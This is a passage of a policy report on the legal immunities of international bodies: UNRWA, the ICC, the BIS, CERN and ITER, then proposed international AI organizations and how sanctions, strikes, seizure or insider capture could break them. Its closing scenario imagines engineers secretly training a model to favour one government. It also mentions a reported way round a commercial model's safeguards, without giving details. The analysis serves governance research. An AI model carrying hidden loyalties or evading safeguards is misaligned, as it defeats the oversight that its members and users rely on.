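These totals show the scale of the harm but not how many attacks were unlawful. They do not separate strikes aimed at UN buildings from damage caused by nearby fighting, or buildings that fighters were using from other buildings. The Court did not decide how many attacks were unlawful either, because the General Assembly had asked it what Israel's obligations were, not whether Israel had breached them.

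Israel argues in its defence that Hamas had taken over much of UNRWA. It told the Court that Hamas fighters operated from UNRWA schools "as a matter of course" and that UNRWA employees took part in the October 2023 attack. It also claimed that at least 1,462 UNRWA employees in Gaza, nearly 12 per cent, belonged to Hamas or other armed groups, and that the UN had ignored two decades of warnings.

The UN's internal investigators examined 19 employees and found that nine might have taken part in the attack. The UN dismissed those nine. The investigators found either no evidence or not enough evidence against the other ten. Israel also said that in October 2024 it killed a Hamas commander who UNRWA confirmed was an employee, according to the news report *World Court says Israel must ensure basic needs in Gaza are met* (2025). A separate review of UNRWA's neutrality, the Colonna Report of April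 2024, found that the agency had stronger safeguards than comparable bodies. But it found that some staff expressed political views in public and some schools used textbooks with problematic content, and it recommended 50 improvements.

The Court concluded that Israel had not substantiated its claim that membership of armed groups was widespread among UNRWA staff. The dismissal of nine people did not show that an agency with more than 17,000 staff in the Palestinian territories had taken sides. Israel objects that neither UN inquiry addressed its real concerns. The objection is fair for individual buildings, because a judgment about UNRWA as a whole does not show whether fighters were using a particular school on a particular day. For the same reason, general claims about Hamas cannot justify each strike.

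The judges also found that a state cannot respond to abuse by withdrawing immunity on its own authority. The UN must help the state's authorities prevent abuse, and must waive an employee's immunity where the Convention requires it. If the UN and the state still disagree, section 30 provides for an advisory opinion, which only an authorized UN body can request.

### Israel's laws against UNRWA

On 28 October 2024, Israel's parliament passed two laws to stop UNRWA's work. One ended the agency's 1967 agreement with Israel, barred Israeli officials from any contact with it, and left its employees open to prosecution. The other banned it from operating on Israeli territory, which in Israel's view includes East Jerusalem. When the laws took effect on 30 January 2025, UNRWA had to leave its East Jerusalem compound. According to the agency, Israel also expelled its international staff from the West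 Bank and kept them out of Gaza. About 12,000 local employees continued working in Gaza.

The International Court of Justice accepted that Israel may refuse to host UN bodies on its own territory. But it held that Israel has no sovereignty over East Jerusalem and cannot make the same decision there alone. An occupying power must respect the UN's immunities in the territory it occupies. Li's article notes that this reasoning has few precedents. However, Israel had agreed in 1967 that the 1946 Convention would govern its relations with UNRWA in the West Bank and Gaza.

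Israel rejected the opinion. The General Assembly had used section 30's term when it observed that a "difference" might exist under the Convention, but its request did not clearly invoke that section. Israel can therefore dispute that it must accept the opinion as decisive.

In January 2026, Israeli forces entered the East Jerusalem compound and bulldozers began to demolish buildings while members of parliament and a government minister watched. UNRWA's head, Lazzarini, called it an "unprecedented attack against a United Nations agency" (*Unprecedented Violation of UN Premises and International Law in East Jerusalem*). Britain's minister for the Middle East and Belgium's foreign minister condemned the demolition, according to Middle East Eye.

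In August, Israel seized another UNRWA site in the city, a vocational school called the Kalandia Training Centre, and began dismantling it while UNRWA staff were present. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, condemned the "unlawful entry" and demanded the centre's return (Arab News' *UN chief blasts ‘unlawful’ Israeli entry into UNRWA’s Kalandia center* (2026)). Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the reason was UNRWA employees' involvement in terrorism, according to i24NEWS's *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem* (2026). A senior UNRWA official said the centre was the agency's last major facility in Jerusalem (Middle East Monitor's *Israel seized refugee agency’s last major facility in Jerusalem* (2026)). UNRWA has also accused the city of taking over its facilities in Shuafat, which the municipality disputes (The Jerusalem Post's *UNRWA accuses Jerusalem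 of seizing Shuafat facilities amid property dispute*).

The law of war does not help Israel much here, because no battle was taking place at the compound or the training centre. A government planning to bulldoze UN offices has time to ask for the UN's consent. Israel's case depends instead on its claim to East Jerusalem and its claimed right to end UNRWA's invitation. Even if both claims were valid, a host that wants an organization to leave must still consult it in good faith and give reasonable notice, as the Court advised in the Alexandria case of 1980.

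### Yemen, where the authority in control signed nothing

The Houthis, an armed movement, control Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and much of the country's north. Yemen is a UN member, but the Houthis are not its internationally recognized government and have not joined the 1946 Convention themselves. They have accused aid workers of spying for the United States and Israel.

In June 2024 the Houthis seized 13 UN staff in raids. Two years later they held 73, according to Khabar Agency's *UN Reports 73 Staff Detained by Houthis, Demands Immediate Release* (2026). On 23 August 2026 the Houthis sent at least six detainees to a special criminal prosecutor in Sanaa, including a UN employee and a UN consultant (Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026)). If a state did this, the UN could invoke the employee's immunity for official acts. The consultant might have stronger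 protection, because the Convention gives experts on UN missions immunity from arrest.

In September 2026 the Houthis took over a compound that several UN agencies shared in the port of Mokha. The eight local UN staff in the area had already left, but fuel and other supplies remained inside, according to Xinhua's *UN voices concern over seizure of aid facility in Yemen's Mokha* (2026).

Late the following month, the Houthis returned the body of Mohammad el Shami, a UN employee they had reportedly detained in the 2024 raids. His family said that he had died about a month earlier and that they had only just heard. He was the second UN employee to die in Houthi detention. Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026) reports that more than 100 people are still in arbitrary detention, a figure that appears to include aid workers from outside the UN.

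The UN's immunities may not bind the Houthis. The International Court of Justice said in 2025 that "all parties to the hostilities" must respect UN premises, but did not explain how this duty binds a group that has signed no treaty. Mageste Castelar Campos describes inviolability as a duty that generally falls on states. The law of war is a firmer basis, since it binds armed groups and prohibits the arbitrary detention of relief workers. In its public appeals over el Shami's death, the UN relied on human rights law and demanded humane treatment, medical care and release.

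The UN has little leverage over the Houthis beyond the aid it provides. In February 2025, after further detentions, it paused its work in Saada, their northern stronghold. That September it moved its senior coordinator from Sanaa to Aden, which the recognized government controls. The detentions continued. Cutting aid further would pressure the Houthis, but the people who depend on it would suffer first.

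### How often remedies follow

| Case | Inquiry or ruling | Compensation | Trials of attackers | UN withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qana, 1996 | UN investigation | Assembly demanded it; Israel did not pay | None known | No |
| Gaza, 2008–09 | UN board | Israel paid $10.5 million | None known | No |
| Gaza, 2014 | UN board | None known | None known | No |
| Gaza, since 2023 | UN inquiries into UNRWA; Court opinion | None known | None known | Partial |
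| East Jerusalem, since 2025 | Court opinion | None known | None known | Forced |
| Yemen, since 2024 | UN has demanded an inquiry | None known | None known | Partial |

An inquiry is the most common remedy. The UN investigated all three earlier cases of shelling, and its reports established facts that the attacker disputed. However, the UN's main inquiries since 2023 have examined the conduct of UNRWA and its staff rather than the strikes on UNRWA buildings.

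Israel is known to have paid compensation in only one of the six cases, the 2009 claim. That claim was easier to settle in some ways, since the war was short, the UN could quickly put a price on the damage, and Israel could pay without accepting the board's legal conclusions. The bill for Qana was much smaller, so cost does not explain why Israel refused to pay it.

No one is known to have stood trial for these attacks. Israel came closest when it reprimanded two senior officers over the shelling of UNRWA's compound in Gaza City in January 2009. One obstacle is that a breach of section 3 makes a state responsible but is not in itself a crime. A prosecutor would have to prove a war crime, such as intentionally attacking a civilian building, under the law of war, which makes an exception for buildings that fighters use.

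The UN has withdrawn more often since 2024, but withdrawing often gives the authority pressing the UN what it wants. Withdrawal does not necessarily end the UN's legal protection. According to de Serpa Soares, premises that the UN vacates temporarily for security reasons stay inviolable as long as it intends to return. The UN can therefore still claim the compound in Mokha, even though its staff left before the Houthis arrived.

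## How do sanctions reach an organization that is immune from lawsuits?

The Houthis had to send armed men to stop UN agencies from working in northern Yemen. A government whose banks and software firms serve much of the world can do similar damage from its own capital by imposing sanctions, which forbid people under its authority to deal with a named target.

Sanctions affect international organizations in two ways. A state may sanction the organization itself, as the United States did with the International Investment Bank in 2023 and the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 2026. An organization may also cut off one of its members because other states have sanctioned that member, as the BIS did with Russia's central bank in 2022.

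### How a sanctions listing works

The US Treasury keeps a list of people and bodies whose property it blocks. According to a note by the law firm Willkie (2025), listing freezes everything the target owns in the United States or that an American holds for it. Americans generally may not do business with the target, and the freeze extends to any company of which it owns at least half.

These rules bind Americans directly, but foreign firms often follow them too. Almost all banks that operate internationally have close ties to the US financial system, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US imposes sanctions on ICC President Tomoko Akane*. The United States can also impose *secondary sanctions*, which punish foreigners for helping a target.

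Suppose State C, which never joined the imaginary Vaccine Reserve, puts it on a sanctions list. The Reserve's bank is in the host country, outside C's jurisdiction, but the bank needs access to C's currency and closes the account to be safe. The firm that runs the Reserve's stock records is based in C and has to stop work. Staff who are nationals of C must resign or risk prosecution at home. The host has kept all its promises, but its headquarters agreement does not oblige a private bank to keep the Reserve as a customer.

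Whether a state breaks the law by sanctioning an international organization depends on what it has promised. The United States has promised not to freeze the UN's accounts, but it never joined the International Investment Bank, the ICC or the treaty on the ICC's immunities, so it owes the bank and the court no comparable treaty duty.

### The International Investment Bank in Budapest

The International Investment Bank began as a Soviet-led development bank for the Eastern bloc. It moved from Moscow to Budapest in 2019 at the invitation of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, according to dpa's *US sanctions Budapest-based development bank*. Hungary gave the bank and its staff broad immunities, which led critics to warn that Russian spies could use the bank as cover. Bulgaria, Czechia, Romania and Slovakia left after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, leaving Hungary as the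 only member from the EU or NATO.

On 12 April 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned the bank, its Moscow subsidiary and three current or former executives, one of them Hungarian. Its announcement, *Treasury Targets Russian Financial Facilitators and Sanctions Evaders Around the World* (2023), gave two legal grounds: that the bank worked in Russia's financial sector, and that the Russian government owned it, controlled it or acted through it. The Treasury also argued that the bank's presence in Budapest helped Russia expand its intelligence work in Europe.

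The second ground largely disregards the bank's separate legal identity. Russia was the dominant shareholder, but the bank belonged to several states under a treaty. A government that treats an organization as an arm of its largest member could use the same reasoning against many other organizations.

Hungary withdrew the next day. Its economic ministry said the sanctions had "rendered the bank's operations meaningless", the Associated Press (2023) reported. By 19 April the bank was leaving Hungary and re-registering, according to the BlackSeaNews sanctions database entry *International Investment Bank*. It returned to Russia without the Hungarian authorities having to search its offices or take it to court. But the bank was already weak, because four members had left and the Treasury thought it was close to default.

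### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague has 125 member states and tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave crimes. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. On 6 February 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which authorized sanctions on people involved in the Court's investigations of Americans and of US allies such as Israel.

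The first target was the Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that he had lost his Microsoft email and that banks in Britain, his home country, had blocked his accounts. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the Court as a whole. Several senior officials left, and the Court warned its American staff that they risked arrest if they returned to the United States.

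Later rounds of sanctions covered judges and deputy prosecutors. In December 2025 the United States sanctioned two appeals judges who had rejected an Israeli challenge, according to JURIST's *US imposes sanctions on two ICC judges who rejected Israeli challenge* (2025). A French judge, Nicolas Guillou, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his online accounts and that he had trouble using bank cards in Europe. The executive order also bars the Court's officials, employees and agents, and their close relatives, from the United States unless the Secretary of State makes an exception, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court*.

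Some suppliers stopped working with the Court before Washington had sanctioned the Court itself. In September 2026 the Dutch firm ProcoliX, which provides cloud services and secure email, dropped its contracts with the Court for fear of sanctions, according to *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026), published by the Russian trade publication CNews. The Court had begun replacing Microsoft's office software with a German alternative in 2025, but ProcoliX's decision suggests that using European suppliers does not necessarily protect the Court from losing services.

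On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the whole Court. It had already used the order against 17 persons, a legal term that can include organizations, according to *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on the specialist blog Mr. Sanctions. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cut off the Court's resources and cripple its ability to operate. He added, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*).

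The Court could keep working at first because the Treasury issued four licences with the sanctions. One allows the transactions needed to keep the Court running for 180 days, until early April 2027. The others cover information technology, the staff pension plan and matters concerning detainees. The State Department said the 180 days would give the Court's members time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The 180-day licence is therefore also a way to bargain with the members.

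The software licence has no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Dutch newspaper report. A State Department spokesperson told the newspaper that sanctions often include exemptions that serve American economic and security interests. Washington may not have wanted to give European customers another reason to abandon American software. But it can withdraw the licence, so the Court now needs American permission for much of its daily work, as the BIS did for its dollars in the 1940s.

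### The American case against the Court

The US government argues that the Court has no authority over citizens of states that never joined it. The U.S. State Department's *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026) calls the Court "corrupt and fatally politicized" and accuses it of an assault on state sovereignty. The objection to the Court's authority has a respectable basis, because international courts generally cannot judge a state without its consent.

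In *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Marc Weller defends the Court's jurisdiction over nationals of non-member states. The Court tries individuals, not states, and its statute covers crimes committed on a member's territory, whoever commits them. Any state may try a foreigner for atrocities, and Weller reasons that states should be able to pool this power and give it to a shared court. He is less convinced by the Court's own claim, which he calls "somewhat daring", that its founders, like those of the UN, could create a body with authority beyond its membership.

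Weller's main argument is persuasive for crimes on the territory of an undisputed member. The Gaza case also depends on the Court's decision to treat Palestine as a member state, which the United States and Israel reject. That dispute over jurisdiction can be argued before the Court's judges, but sanctions put personal pressure on the judges who have to decide it.

American courts have given some protection to Americans who work with the ICC. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the order against two human rights advocates, on free speech grounds. Four organizations filed another challenge in August 2026, according to one of them, in Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026). MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the Court's judges are also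 suing to overturn the order and the sanctions on them.

### Could Europe block the sanctions?

The EU said it "deeply regrets" the October sanctions and asked Washington to reverse them. It also welcomed the American offer to discuss the dispute with the Court's members (The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (2026)). The EU's main legal tool is the Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids people and companies in the EU from complying with foreign laws listed in its annex. The European Commission would have to add the American order to that annex for the statute to apply to it.

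The chairs of five European Parliament bodies asked the European Commission to use the statute, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court* (2026). A network of civil society groups made the same request in the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026). The network warned that European banks, insurers and technology firms might stop serving the Court, and that fear of sanctions was already discouraging groups from giving it evidence. The Commission had still not acted by 3 November, when Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged it to use the statute before the 180-day licence expires.

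The statute would give a Dutch bank a legal reason to keep the Court's account, but it could not secure the bank's access to dollars if Washington retaliated. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by a Palestinian human rights group that favours using the statute, concedes that governments have applied it rarely and inconsistently. In 2018 the EU extended the statute to cover renewed American sanctions on Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway. The Court would be easier to protect than companies trading with Iran, because its needs are smaller and a few institutions with little American business could meet many of them. European governments would probably have to provide the services themselves or guarantee firms against losses.

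### The BIS and Russia's central bank

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the BIS suspended the access of the Russian central bank, one of its members, to all its services and meetings. A spokesperson said the BIS was following sanctions "as applicable" and would not be used to get round them, according to Reuters' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). The statement did not identify which body within the BIS made the decision or cite any article of the BIS's statutes.

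Western sanctions had barred Russia's central bank from dealing with banks in the countries that imposed them. But economists had been unsure whether the sanctions covered its accounts at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), according to RegTech Africa's *Russia suspended from Bank for International Settlements*. Their doubt was reasonable, because the BIS's charter protects deposits from government restrictions. The BIS could have used its immunity to keep serving Russia, but most of its leading shareholders were from the sanctioning countries, and it needed those countries' banks to do business.

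The National Bank of Ukraine had also asked for the suspension, as it recounts in *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank’s Access to BIS Services*. Russia's central bank remained a shareholder but could no longer use any money it had at the BIS. The announcement did not say how much that was. By contrast, the BIS never suspended the Reichsbank during the Second World War.

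In October 2024 the BIS also left mBridge, a system for making payments between countries in central banks' digital currencies. It had developed the system with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia's central bank joined later. Such a system could let countries trade without dollars or American banks. The BIS's general manager, Agustín Carstens, announced the exit just over a week after Russia promoted alternative payment systems at a summit of the BRICS countries.

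Carstens denied that the decision to leave mBridge was political and said the project was mature enough for its partners to run. He also stressed that the BIS could not work with countries under sanctions. Russia had never belonged to mBridge, so the BIS excluded nobody and no Russian money was at stake. If the BIS meant to keep the system away from Russia, leaving was a poor way to do it, because the remaining central banks kept the technology and the BIS gave up its say in who could join.

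### CERN ends one agreement and keeps another

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had more to lose by excluding Russia. Russia was an observer, not a member, and its institutes took part under a cooperation agreement. CERN's Council, in which the member states vote, suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022. It later decided not to renew the five-year agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024.

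Because of the decision, about 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost their place in CERN's experiments and their access to new data before publication, although Russians employed by institutes elsewhere could stay. CERN kept using the equipment Russia had already supplied, including brass from old Russian naval shells and thousands of Russian-made crystals in one detector at its main accelerator. But CERN and its partners had to find about 40 million Swiss francs to cover work Russia had promised for an upgrade of the accelerator.

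CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. The institute is also an international organization, but Russia hosts it and pays most of its budget. Ukraine wanted CERN to end this agreement as well, but in June 2024 the CERN Council decided not to, and it continued for another five years from January 2025. Some scientists based in Russia can therefore still work with CERN through the institute, while colleagues at a Moscow university cannot.

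### Why Russia stayed in ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Each non-European member contributes about 9 per cent of the construction cost, mostly by making parts, and all seven share the resulting knowledge.

ITER's Council did not exclude Russia after the invasion, and the ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. A member other than the EU may leave once the agreement has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction cost. Russia kept delivering parts. In November 2022 it shipped from St Petersburg a ring-shaped magnet about nine metres across, which reached France the following February. Russian scientists also kept their access to the project's results.

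### Did shared hardware protect Russia?

One explanation for the different outcomes is that partners will not exclude a state whose equipment they cannot replace, whatever the treaty allows. ITER fits this explanation well because the magnet had taken years to make and the reactor could not work without it. The table compares ITER with CERN, the BIS and ExoMars, a European Space Agency mission to Mars for which Russia was to supply the rocket and most of the landing craft.

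| Partnership | Russia's contribution | Replaceable? | Legal way out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Deposits and shares | Yes | Unclear | Suspended |
| CERN and Russia | Parts, money, scientists | Mostly | Expiry every five years | Ended |
| CERN and Dubna | Parts, money, scientists | Mostly | Expiry every five years | Kept |
| ExoMars | Rocket and landing craft | Only with years of delay | Partnership without membership | Ended |
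| ITER | Magnets and other reactor parts | Only with years of delay | No expulsion clause | Kept |

ExoMars counts against the explanation. The spacecraft was nearly ready for its planned September 2022 launch, but the agency suspended the mission that March and ended the partnership in July. Replacing the Russian parts delayed the launch to 2028 at the earliest. Hardware also doesn't easily explain the two CERN decisions, since Dubna's contribution was not clearly harder to replace than that of Russia's own institutes. Dubna's status as an international organization with several members probably helped it more.

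The legal text matters as well as the hardware. CERN only had to let an agreement lapse, whereas ITER's members would have had to invent a procedure for expulsion. But the text does not fully explain the outcomes either. The Danube Commission's members stopped treating Russia as a party even though their convention has no expulsion clause, and Russia contributed little that the commission needed. A member thus seems safest when it is hard to replace and the treaty offers no easy way to remove it, though ITER is the only case here that combines the two.

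### The case for exclusion and the case against

Exclusion is easiest to defend when an organization's services could help pay for a war. If the BIS had kept serving Russia's central bank, it could have given Moscow access to foreign currency that the sanctions were meant to block. An organization that keeps serving an aggressor may also lose the members that oppose the aggressor, or those members' banks and companies may no longer want to deal with the organization.

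The argument is weaker for CERN, whose research has little direct military use. Supporters of exclusion could point out that the Russian state funded the country's institutes, that some had links to weapons research, and that hundreds of university heads signed a letter in March 2022 supporting the invasion. Letting the institutes stay in CERN would also have given the Russian government some prestige.

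Opponents of exclusion argue that it punishes scientists, including some who publicly opposed the war, for decisions they did not make. CERN kept working with Soviet scientists after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, and its founders had wanted science to bring former enemies together. Opponents also see a double standard, because CERN did not cut off American institutes after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

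Exclusion also gives other states a reason to be careful about what they put into a shared organization. A government that might face sanctions will prefer to keep its deposits at home and to build payment systems and laboratories that its rivals cannot close to it. This drawback is hard to measure, and in the BIS's case the benefit of exclusion probably outweighed it. At CERN the benefit was mostly symbolic, and the Council reduced it by keeping the agreement with Dubna.

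## Would an international AI body's immunities hold in a war or an acute rivalry?

States that set up a joint organization to build or control advanced AI would share something more valuable than bank deposits or reactor magnets. No such organization exists, but researchers have published several plans for one since 2023. At least two of these plans, including one with a draft treaty, contain nothing on immunities, withdrawal or war.

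### Three plans for a developer and one for a controller

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Its goal would be safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Members would ban anyone else from training a model with more than about 10^24 (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. MAGIC would work at one highly secure site in a politically neutral country such as Singapore, though Hausenloy and his colleagues also mention a looser version with fewer than ten laboratories. Members would stop exporting AI chips to states outside the treaty and to members that broke its rules.

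*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, takes its model from the body that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The paper recounts that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of Intelsat's votes but needed some allied support for important decisions.

A later paper, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and half of the data centres. One or more companies would develop the AI under contract. Enforcing the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block enforcement against itself.

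"CERN for AI" refers to several different plans. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, favours a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the EU can create under its own founding treaties. The first members would be European states and trusted partners such as Canada. A Joint Undertaking would have a narrower legal basis than CERN. A Science|Business commentary, *The European Commission is playing with words*, attributes CERN's success partly to its founding treaty and its independence from any one state or the Commission. A Joint Undertaking's protections would come mainly from EU law, which does not bind the United States or China.

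A controller would restrict AI without building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China, each with a veto, would jointly run a body that tracks AI chips and stops large training runs. A member could leave on 12 months' notice but would have to give up its AI chips. Like the IAEA, such a body would own little worth seizing but would need access to sites inside its members' territory.

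### Why an AI developer is harder to protect than a bank

In 1940 the League's economists could leave Geneva by bus and start work again in Princeton. A large computing site, which can use as much electricity as a city, cannot move with its staff. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, considers putting one deep underground. Construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders.

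The organization would also depend on a few foreign suppliers. Forethought describes TSMC, a chipmaker in Taiwan, and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, as currently irreplaceable. Chips wear out and become outdated, so the organization would have to keep buying them. The company that runs the data centre is another weak point. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that a government with jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control it, because the operator's home government can act through the operator.

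A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. The BIS gave back looted gold in 1948, but nobody could be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen model. A backup abroad would let the organization keep its model if it lost its main site, but each backup gives thieves another target.

AGI's military value creates further problems. Forethought expects AGI to help with intelligence, strategy, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research. Even Intelsat, whose satellites were mainly commercial, struggled to get technical information from military systems because of American arms-export rules. Military use can also make a data centre a lawful target, under the same test that applies to a UN school.

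Legal remedies may also be too slow. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused its AI work, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Egypt's agreement with the WHO provided for a year of talks and then two years' notice before either side could end it. On that timetable, an AI developer could lose its lead well before it won a legal dispute.

### Data centres as targets

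On 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli forces attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

The strikes knocked out two of the three separate zones in Amazon's Emirati service. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre standards body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments. Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported the US military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military*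 (2026). About a month later, another Iranian strike reportedly damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*).

These sites belonged to a company and had no immunity, so the strikes do not show how Iran would have treated an international organization. They do suggest that putting a data centre in a third country gives it little protection. The UAE and Bahrain had not taken part in the American and Israeli attack on Iran, although both host American forces.

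*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a stronger motive for states to attack. It argues that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on highly advanced AI, because the rival could use the AI to dominate other states, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. A threatened state would begin with spying, move on to secret sabotage and open cyberattacks, and might then bomb data centres or power plants. The paper says bombing would probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks could do enough damage. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

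The argument is about projects that seek dominance. An organization that included all the main rivals might not alarm any of them, but Forethought's version could easily alarm China, which would not be a founder. Forethought acknowledges that excluding China could lead to a race or conflict, and its plan would encourage China to join later. Iran's strikes are evidence that states can hit data centres, but not that they would do so to stop an AI project.

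### The American export order of June 2026

The United States has already shown how quickly it can cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which it understood to be a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former State Department legal adviser, discusses the controls as unprecedented.

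Anthropic restored access to Fable about two and a half weeks later, after working with the government on its concerns (Fortune (2026)). The commentary *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because other companies offered similar capabilities. An organization like MAGIC would lack that protection because it would have no competitors.

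The order also affected companies that had not received it. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the outcome as licensing in all but name, although the government's framework for new models is officially voluntary. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in October, and it was unclear whether it let companies share models with foreign governments. An international organization that relied on an American developer would need to know this before signing a contract.

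### A crisis at a laboratory in Singapore

Suppose forty states, including the United States and China, set up a World AI Laboratory with one computing site in Singapore. Its treaty gives it the protections of the 1946 Convention against every member. TSMC makes the Laboratory's chips in Taiwan to American designs. The Laboratory is about to finish a model far better than any national one when the United States and China come close to war over Taiwan.

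The United States would probably begin with *action against things it controls*, which takes little effort and is easy to reverse. It could forbid American companies to maintain the Laboratory's chips and software or to give foreign nationals access to American technology. Most of the staff would be foreign nationals, so work could stop within a day. China could blockade Taiwan. The chips already in Singapore would keep working, but the Laboratory could not replace the ones that failed. Singapore generates most of its electricity from natural gas, and the countries that sell it gas could threaten to stop. The Laboratory's immunities would not prevent any of this unless its treaty expressly forbade members to cut off its supplies.

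Singapore, the host, might commit an *open breach* by sending police into the site to copy the model, perhaps because Washington had promised to defend the country in return. An arbitrator would easily find a breach but could not undo the copying. If war broke out, China might fire missiles at the site because it feared that American forces were about to get the model. This would break China's promise of inviolability, but China would probably claim self-defence and say that the site was a military objective.

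*Capture from within* could affect the model as well as the management. A director loyal to one government might give it early access to the model, or engineers might secretly train the model to favour that government. Forethought's draft treaty provides for rules against a model loyal to any one country or person, but inviolability would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the Laboratory followed them.

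*Exit* would be especially damaging because the ban on outside development would bind only members. If the United States or China left, it could recall its researchers and start training its own models, and the other would have a strong reason to follow. Intelsat declined more slowly, keeping its near-monopoly for over a decade before losing business to regional satellites and undersea cables. The United States had less political need for it after the Cold War, and it became a private company in 2001.

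### A promise that binds in war

Drafters could copy the charter of the Bank for International Settlements and state that the organization's protections apply in peace and in war. The promise should bind every member, because a headquarters agreement binds only the host country. It should also cover chips, backups and money that companies hold for the organization, and forbid members from ordering suppliers to cut the organization off.

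This wording would make it hard to argue that war suspends the treaty. But Britain had made a similar promise to the BIS and overrode it as soon as it went to war. A government would have even less reason to keep the promise if the organization continued to supply its enemy with models useful in combat. A ban on military use would help, but governments that wanted to join partly for military advantage might then refuse.

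### Several sites, or a neutral host

If the organization had several sites, no single host could stop its work. The sites would have to be in different countries, since the three zones of Amazon's Emirati service were all within range of the same drones. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

More sites would also mean more guards, engineers and governments with physical access to the models. The MAGIC paper concedes that a network of laboratories would be harder to secure and control. Forethought's plan would also put half the computing in the United States. Washington could seize that half on its own, while the other half might be spread over several countries that would have to act together to match it.

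A neutral host has less reason to favour one side. The MAGIC proposal suggests Singapore, partly because it has good relations with both the United States and China. But such a host may be too weak to resist either, as Switzerland's treatment of the League showed. A neutral host would also have to import chips and perhaps fuel, and the more it relied on one power for them, the less its neutrality would protect the organization. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an American-led project with allies, leaves the location of the computers open but discusses possible sites within the United States. A site there would secure electricity and chips, but the host would be the member most able to misuse its position.

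### Splitting control of the model

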